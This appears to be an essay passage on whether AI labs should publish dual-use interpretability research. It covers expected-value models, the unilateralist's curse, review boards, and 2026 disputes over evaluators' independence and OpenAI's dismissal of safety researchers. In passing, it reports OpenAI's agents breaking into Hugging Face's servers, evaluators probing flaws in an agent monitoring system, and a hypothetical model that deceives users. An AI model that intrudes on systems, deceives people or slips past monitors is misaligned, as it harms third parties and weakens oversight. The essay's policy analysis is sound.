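Neel Nanda wanted to publish interpretability work and make it easy to build on, except for results that directly help capabilities without improving anyone's understanding of models. Nanda called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that needs academics, some of whom will be excited about capabilities. Nanda thought choosing good projects mattered more than publication rules, because a team with a result too harmful to publish should usually have worked on something else. Nanda also wanted researchers to gain status by understanding models rather than by raising the models' scores.

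Nanda's choice of projects has since changed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering models. The team now looks for safety problems on which it can test its progress using today's models. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda described the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". If more teams work this way, reviewers should see fewer surprising foundational results and more methods whose effects a lab can measure before release. But a method that makes today's models behave better may also make them better products, as RLHF did.

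Stephen Casper's advice to avoid work that is too risky to publish is stricter. He added that anyone who does take on risky work should have given up any financial gain from it. That condition would remove one motive for judging a result too kindly, but it would exclude most AI company employees who own shares in their employer.

The correlation argument is a problem for both approaches. If the most useful safety research is also the most dangerous, a team that avoids danger will avoid the research that might have helped most. Nanda acknowledged that teams also can't always predict the danger.

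Somebody else may do the work anyway. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest moving to safer topics but concede that commercial researchers might then do the riskier work less cautiously and promote it more recklessly. They think the loss would be small because commercial researchers vastly outnumber those who care most about safety. But if so, one safety researcher's paper should also hardly affect capabilities, which could weaken the case for changing topics.

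*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) explains why the paper might matter after all. The post puts the number of people working on AI at about 300,000, with about 300 of them in alignment. But by its count, ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, had only about 50 papers on the robustness of deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that year's work. Most of the 50 dealt with present-day applications. By the post's guess, only about ten people's worth of effort goes into the kind of robustness that would help someone build superintelligent AI. A safety researcher who takes such systems seriously is likely to work on that kind, and so can make a noticeable difference to capabilities without meaning to.

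### Share within a closed network

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted such research to continue, but with limits on who learns about it. In *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

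Soares didn't want to close the whole field immediately, because in 2023 it seemed far from insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and secrecy would have slowed its growth. But Soares expected that a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would first find serious capability improvements, and would have to go private before finding them. Lucius wanted to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, even agreements that relied only on people's honour, so that researchers wouldn't have to build the system near the end, when they would have the least time to spare.

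The commenter 1a3orn replied to Soares that secrecy does more harm than people think if they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight. 1a3orn argued that much of the field's work is building tools, which get better because people use them. For example, thousands of people have improved PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, by complaining, fixing bugs and adding options. Looking five years ahead, 1a3orn preferred a world where interpretability tools had brought capabilities forward by six months, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so, to a world without the tools or the six-month advance. 1a3orn admitted that the picture of interpretability as tool-building might be wrong.

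Methods of misuse improve with use too, as the refusal finding showed. The argument is also weaker for an insight that can be explained in a paragraph. 1a3orn accepted that secrecy might not do tremendous harm if one big insight could solve interpretability. A lab persuaded by this might release its tools more readily than its theories.

A closed network would also have trouble finding members. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of the leading interpretability researchers, and both compete to build the most capable models. An employee who joined would have to keep secrets from the colleagues training the next model, or the company would have to promise not to use its own discoveries. Another commenter pointed out that the people most willing to hold back are those who worry most about alignment. If they withdraw, the fastest progress may come from people who share freely and assume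 more capable models will align themselves.

### Widen the audience in steps

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. A lab would publish work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and would at first share work with a lot of potential only with a few trusted people and organisations. The audience matters because most people in machine learning either care more about capabilities than alignment or have careers that reward capabilities, so a larger audience will probably include more people who read a paper with capabilities in mind. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* likewise argues that the effect of safety research in general depends on who receives an idea and what they choose to do with it.

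This is the easiest of the proposals for a single lab to adopt, since it doesn't depend on what other labs do. But a lab could wrongly conclude that a result won't improve models because its first readers saw no way to use it. If five alignment researchers read the superposition paper and don't see how it could improve a model, that may be because none of them designs models. The people who found a use for induction heads were model designers looking for an alternative to attention. The first readers should include someone who knows how to build models and has agreed not to use the result.

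The steps also aren't fully separate. Nanda's work on modular arithmetic circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. A lab that posts a result on a small forum should be prepared for it to reach a much wider audience.

### A worked decision

An example with invented numbers shows where these positions differ. Suppose the lab thinks its superposition paper has a 90% chance of being a minor advance, such as a better way to separate concepts in trained models, and a 10% chance of being a major one that leads to much cheaper networks. The lab scores full publication in points, both for its benefit to safety and for the harm from faster capabilities progress.

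| If the result is | Chance | Safety benefit | Capability harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Major | 10% | 20 | 40 |

Full publication has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 points and an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.45 points. Its net score is therefore 2.9 − 4.45 = −1.55, which is worse than the score of zero for withholding the paper completely.

Suppose the lab could instead show the paper to a small group, which would keep 40% of the benefit and cause 5% of the harm. This scores 0.4 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 4.45 = 0.94, so limited sharing is the best of the three options. But in nine cases out of ten, full publication would have turned out slightly better, scoring 0.5 against about 0.38. Staff who looked back on a series of such decisions would usually conclude that the lab had been too cautious.

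The answer depends heavily on how much harm a major result would do. If H is that harm, the expected harm of full publication is 0.45 + 0.1H. Full publication beats limited sharing when

2.9 − (0.45 + 0.1H) > 0.4 × 2.9 − 0.05 × (0.45 + 0.1H),

which is true only if H is below about 13.8. Between 13.8 and 24.5, publishing is better than withholding the paper but worse than sharing it with the group.

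In the table, the benefit is twice the harm for a minor result but only half the harm for a major one. If harm and benefit were proportional, the major result would have the same ratio as the minor one and do 10 points of harm, and the lab should publish. To justify secrecy here, the lab needs a reason to think the ratio gets worse for major results, in addition to the correlation that worries Hobbhahn and Chan. One reason might be that a cheaper kind of network would attract far more developers than safety researchers.

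The chance of a major result matters just as much. With the table's values, full publication is the better choice only if that chance is below about 0.5%. Richard and Soares could agree about every minor paper and still reach opposite conclusions about this one, because only one of them thinks a major result is a remote possibility.

### Leaks and the cost of secrecy

The 5% figure for harm assumes that nobody in the group leaks the paper. If somebody posts it online, the outcome is the same as full publication. If it leaks only to a company that uses it to build better models, the world suffers all of the harm but gets no extra benefit, and the score falls to −3.29.

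| Change to the example | Limited sharing | Full publication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | −1.55 |
| 25% chance of a leak to everyone | 0.32 | −1.55 |
| 25% chance of a leak to one AI developer | −0.12 | −1.55 |
| 60% chance of a leak to one AI developer | −1.60 | −1.55 |
| Sharing keeps 20% of the benefit, not 40% | 0.36 | −1.55 |
| Sharing keeps 5% of the benefit | −0.08 | −1.55 |
| A major result does 10 points of harm, not 40 | 1.09 | 1.45 |

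Limited sharing is better than withholding the paper only if the chance of a leak is below about 38% for a public leak, or about 22% for a leak to one developer. By Conjecture's formula, a group of five people who are each 95% reliable has a 23% chance of leaking. If the chance of a leak to one developer is above about 59%, even full publication is better than limited sharing, because safety researchers would get the paper too.

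The 40% figure matters most if 1a3orn is right about tools, because a tool that only a few people use may never get the thousands of small improvements that would make it valuable. If limited sharing keeps just 10% of the benefit rather than 40%, full publication becomes the better choice whenever a major result would do less than about 23 points of harm, up from 13.8. Limited sharing also takes staff time for vetting people, keeping lists and answering requests. A burden equivalent to one point would cancel its whole advantage over withholding the paper.

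Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so a lab shouldn't treat a score of 0.94 as a finding. It can still ask each reviewer to estimate them. Two reviewers who disagree about whether to publish may find that they differ only on the risk of a leak, which they can then discuss or try to reduce.

### Split the result, record the reasons and set a date

The lab could split the superposition paper. It could publish the method for separating concepts in trained models and share only with the small group the explanation of why the concepts don't interfere, which is the part most likely to inspire a new network. Suppose the published part carries half of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. Releasing it scores about 1.0, and sharing the rest with the group adds nearly 0.4. The total of about 1.4 is higher than the score of any option for the undivided paper in the original example. This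 works only if readers can't infer the explanation from the published method, so someone outside the team should try to do so before the release.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search by placing posts online, divided its results in a similar way. It reported its measurements but withheld the templates for generating posts and other tools that would have made manipulation easier. The team said it might release aggregate measurements and other harmless material after a review, so that outsiders could check the findings. They reasoned that manipulators could already buy the know-how, and that defenders needed the figures to decide what to fix first.

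Some results are harder to divide. Goodfire's technique for selective learning has one part that shows what a model is about to learn and another that changes it. A lab with a similar technique could publish only the first part. Other developers could then check their training examples for unwanted lessons, but they would have to find their own way to remove those lessons.

The lab should write down its reasons whichever option it chooses. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of whether its technique makes dangerous misuse more likely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers report safety gains and capability side effects together, so that they can show a reduction in total risk. It also suggests avoiding any increase in general capabilities, which may be impossible for major results if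 the correlation between safety and capability holds.

The record has to be more detailed when a lab withholds a paper, because outsiders can't supply what is missing. It should include each reviewer's estimates of the benefit, the harm and the chance of a major result, and list any commercial reason separately. It should also list what would change the decision. For the superposition paper, that might be another group publishing the same explanation, or a failed attempt to use the explanation to build a better network.

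Finally, the lab should set a date for a second review. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* accepts that a team may learn something surprising and decide not to publish it, but argues that secrets lose their value quickly. By then, the lab may know whether its result was minor or major. If it could find out immediately, it would publish a minor result and keep a major one within the group, raising its expected score in the original example from 0.94 to 1.05.

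That gain is small, but it grows as secrecy loses more of the result's benefit. If limited sharing keeps only 20% of the benefit, the lab would raise its score from 0.36 to 0.65 by knowing which kind of result it has. Labs should therefore review their tools soonest, since tools probably lose the most when few people use them. They should also decide in advance what happens if nobody does the review. A lab could let the restriction on a tool lapse on the chosen date unless somebody renews it, but require a decision before it releases a foundational insight.

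## Who should decide?

Somebody needs the authority to withhold a result, however carefully a lab estimates its benefit and harm. The authors know the result best, but they also gain the most from publishing it. People with less to gain usually know less about the result or take longer to decide, and some have interests of their own.

### The candidates

The entries below are rough judgements, since nobody has tested these arrangements against each other on interpretability papers.

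| Who decides | What they know | What could sway them | Speed | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | Most about the result, often little about misuse | Credit, jobs and promotion | Immediate | Their managers |
| A research director | The lab's other work and plans | The lab's income and reputation | Days | The chief executive and board |
| An internal committee | Safety, security and policy | Their jobs at the lab | Weeks | The lab's leaders |
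| Outside experts | Risks the lab may overlook | Fees, or continued access to the lab | Weeks | Often nobody, if their advice is secret |
| A body shared by several labs | Whether other labs have the same result | Competition between its members | Weeks or months | Its member labs |
| A conference | Whether the science is good | Prestige | Months | The research community |
| A government | Secret intelligence about threats | Military, economic and political aims | Months or longer | Courts and voters |

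Authors have a strong incentive to publish, according to Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. A paper at a major conference brings status, and companies and universities sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. Authors should still be the first to assess a paper, because anyone else could easily miss a detail like Anthropic's smeared key.

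A research director can notice that a harmless-looking paper becomes dangerous alongside another of the lab's papers. But the director also has to think about the lab's income, which can sway the decision toward publishing or withholding. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that papers help a company attract investment and talented staff. A director may therefore want to publish an impressive result that ought to stay private. If the result would improve the lab's own models, the director may instead want to keep it from competitors, even when publishing it would do more good.

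Wasil and colleagues recommend an internal board with at least one member from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would skim every paper and exempt those that clearly carry little risk. They would study the rest and send a recommendation to the lab's leaders, perhaps within two weeks. At the publication rates of the time, when OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need a full review.

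Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a release the lab's leaders wanted. The proposal also has the board consider corporate interests alongside catastrophic risks, but a lab could separate the two by having the board advise only on safety.

Outside experts don't depend on the lab for a salary, but each extra reader raises the chance of a leak. A body shared by several labs would make leaks a bigger problem because its members compete. But it could find out that three labs had made the same discovery, which none of them could learn alone. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation might eventually run a review board for the industry.

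Conferences usually act too late. Their reviewers judge papers on scientific merit, and Shevlane notes that authors often post a preprint while they wait for a decision. If a conference rejected the imagined superposition paper as too dangerous, anyone might already be able to read it. Some conferences have introduced ethics rules, which may at least prompt authors to think about harm before they submit.

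A government can force a lab to comply and can be voted out. But American officials took months to consider the H5N1 papers, and the NSA had its own reasons to prefer weak encryption.

A lab could combine several of these approaches. Authors could screen every paper, and an internal committee could rule on those that might help people build more capable models, misuse existing ones or evade a detector. The lab could consult outsiders only about results that might be major advances, where a mistake would matter most. This would avoid delaying routine papers, but each lab would still decide alone, which causes problems when several labs have the same result.

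### When several groups have the same result

Suppose five groups independently discover a way to make training much cheaper, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group assesses the result honestly but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one group publishes, which makes the result public even if the others withhold it. With ten groups, that chance rises to 65%.

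Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why an unsafe result can be published even if nobody is selfish or biased towards publishing. When any group can publish alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of the result. As the number of groups grows, so does the chance that somebody's view is much too favourable. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

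In their model, an action has a true value, which may be negative. Each agent estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of acting by mistake. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and about 58% with five.

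The same thing can happen within one team. In one of their imagined cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think the discovery is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

The most obvious remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the groups may still disagree afterward, and that when the information is dangerous, the dispute can be about whether to share it at all. A lab that had found a cheaper training method would have to reveal something about it to learn whether its competitors had found it too.

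Groups that can't talk to each other can be more cautious about publishing. Each group should imagine that every other group with the result has decided to withhold it, because its own decision matters only in that case. If all the others thought the result was too dangerous, the group has reason to doubt its own estimate of the danger.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious each agent should be when good and bad actions are equally common. Four agents do best if each acts only when it estimates the action's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. For an action with a true value of −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9%. An action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

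Members of a group can also keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting, though few people would accept it. American microbiologists used a more practical version in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research.

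Groups with the same finding could also vote on whether to publish it and accept the outcome. If they can't hold a vote, each can publish only if it expects that most of the others would want it to.

### When one veto is enough

A rule that everyone must agree, like Conjecture's, creates the opposite problem. If the five groups have found a lie detector that they ought to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing it, there is a 41% chance that it stays secret. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

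The table compares different rules for five groups that each have a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful result | Chance of blocking a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen group decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least three must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| At least four must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

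A simple majority makes both mistakes rare. Since publication is hard to reverse, a group of labs might reasonably require four votes to publish results that could do great harm.

These figures assume the groups make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same bad argument, they will be wrong together 10% of the time under every rule. A 10% error rate may also be optimistic, given how often the researchers in TASTE disagreed. If each group is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 16% of the time, and there is an 83% chance that at least one group would release a harmful result.

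A group can also agree to hide something the public ought to know. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may better remember the cases where acting alone turned out well than those where it turned out badly. They also suggest that a vote could include people outside the group, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

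If an AI lab's interpretability team finds signs that the lab's model deceives users, everyone who could release that finding may work for the lab. A vote among them on whether to publish would leave out the users the model may be deceiving.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

Bringing in outsiders helps only if they are free to disagree with the lab. Two disputes in October 2026 raised doubts about whether they are, though neither was about releasing an interpretability result.

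In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed independent reporting by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that reports might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take information to rivals. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in talks with some evaluators, one person said.

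Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

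The agreements that followed gave some evaluators considerable freedom. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

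OpenAI's terms vary too. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says it will control its own report on how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms, which don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

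An earlier exercise is less consistent with OpenAI's reply. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

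A lab can also influence a report without a veto, because it decides whom to invite back. METR and Redwood had investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings but admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they wrote, edited and redacted their report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of an evaluation team and can choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

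Goodfire's new role at OpenAI could soon raise these questions about interpretability itself. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Mother Jones found the details of this agreement the vaguest of the four OpenAI announced in November. If Goodfire found a general insight into how models learn, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to keep it private, and outsiders don't know who would have the final say on publishing it.

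### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, but gave no details.

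The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

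The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, as the suspected source of a press report about a technique in OpenAI's latest model.

Balesni and Korbak used disappearing messages on the app Signal, and said OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni said he shared a proposal with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised the conversation and he had removed company secrets.

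Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

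Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced the kind of rule that any lab with dangerous secrets needs. If the researchers are right, it punished them for working closely with outsiders on safety, including an evaluator it had invited in. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. If so, members of an internal publication committee might also hesitate to oppose their managers.

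The dispute also shows that people can have different reasons to withhold or share the same information. OpenAI has commercial reasons to protect its models' designs, and a safety reviewer might also want to withhold them. But the dismissed researchers worried that some new designs would make models harder to monitor, and wanted companies to agree not to pursue them. Companies could hardly negotiate or enforce such an agreement without revealing something about the designs they were considering.

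### Secret criteria

If a lab keeps its criteria secret to avoid pointing people towards dangerous ideas, the public can't tell a careful policy from an empty one, or a safety decision from a commercial one.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't share everything about its safety work publicly, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. A lab could do the same with its publication rules by letting an outsider read them and report whether they are sound and whether staff follow them.

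The outsider would need to see the withheld papers too, and labs may refuse. Anthropic doesn't show even METR its model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. An auditor with the same access as METR couldn't judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold an insight that suggested a new architecture, yet Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest results.

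The auditor could still check the procedure. Records without the technical details could show who reviewed the paper, whether they disagreed, what reasons they gave and whether the lab has revisited the decision. This check would reveal whether the lab followed its own rules, but not whether it judged the result correctly.

### What exists and what people have only proposed

Labs and evaluators already use some safeguards of this kind, but mostly for assessments of models rather than decisions about research papers.

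| Safeguard | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | METR has reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a risk report | An audit of decisions to withhold research papers |
| Published counts | No leading lab appears to publish any | Yearly totals of withheld papers, with reasons |
| Appeals | Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI to a board committee | Appeals by researchers whose papers a lab has withheld |
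| Recusal | Conflict-of-interest rules for some outside evaluators | Recusal of a lab's own reviewers if they have a commercial stake |

The closest precedent for an audit dates from 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions and commented publicly on Anthropic's redaction decisions. An auditor of publication decisions could similarly compare a withheld paper with the lab's stated reasons for withholding it, and check whether the lab had used the result in its own models.

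Such an auditor should agree in advance how to report what it can't show. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies could redact non-public information or withdraw at any point. METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers weren't told that some interesting supporting details had been removed. But it sent companies the draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. A lab's auditor could keep that rule and also report the number of redactions.

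A lab's count of withheld papers would be more credible if the lab couldn't change it later. Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers store each withheld paper in an encrypted private archive, with a timestamp and a short statement of why they held it back. They would release the paper once another team published something similar, or could choose to release it after a set period. An auditor could count the papers in the archive without publishing their titles.

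The time stamp would also help authors prove they made a discovery first. The physicist Robert Hooke did this in the seventeenth century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram. Wasil and colleagues admit that the two teams would probably still share citations, and that people may disagree about whether two papers are similar enough.

Even an accurate count of withheld papers could mislead, because a lab that withheld none might be very open, or its researchers might have stopped submitting anything that managers would dislike. The lab should also publish how many papers its reviewers considered, how many they delayed and how many they changed. It could report safety and commercial reasons separately, and an auditor could then check them against the records.

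Transluce's agreement with OpenAI offers a model for appeals. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which matters because executives may have a larger commercial stake than the person who made the original decision. Wasil and colleagues propose letting researchers argue for publishing a paper when a lab's default is secrecy. A lab should also let staff appeal against publication, and delay it while somebody considers the objection.

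Recusal is harder inside a company than outside it, because a lab that excluded every employee with shares might have nobody left to review its papers. For outside evaluators, Anthropic says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cool-off periods and disclosing conflicts, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. For its own reviews, a lab could exclude people who run its products or sales, make the other reviewers declare their holdings, and require the agreement of at least one person who owns no shares and doesn't work for the lab.
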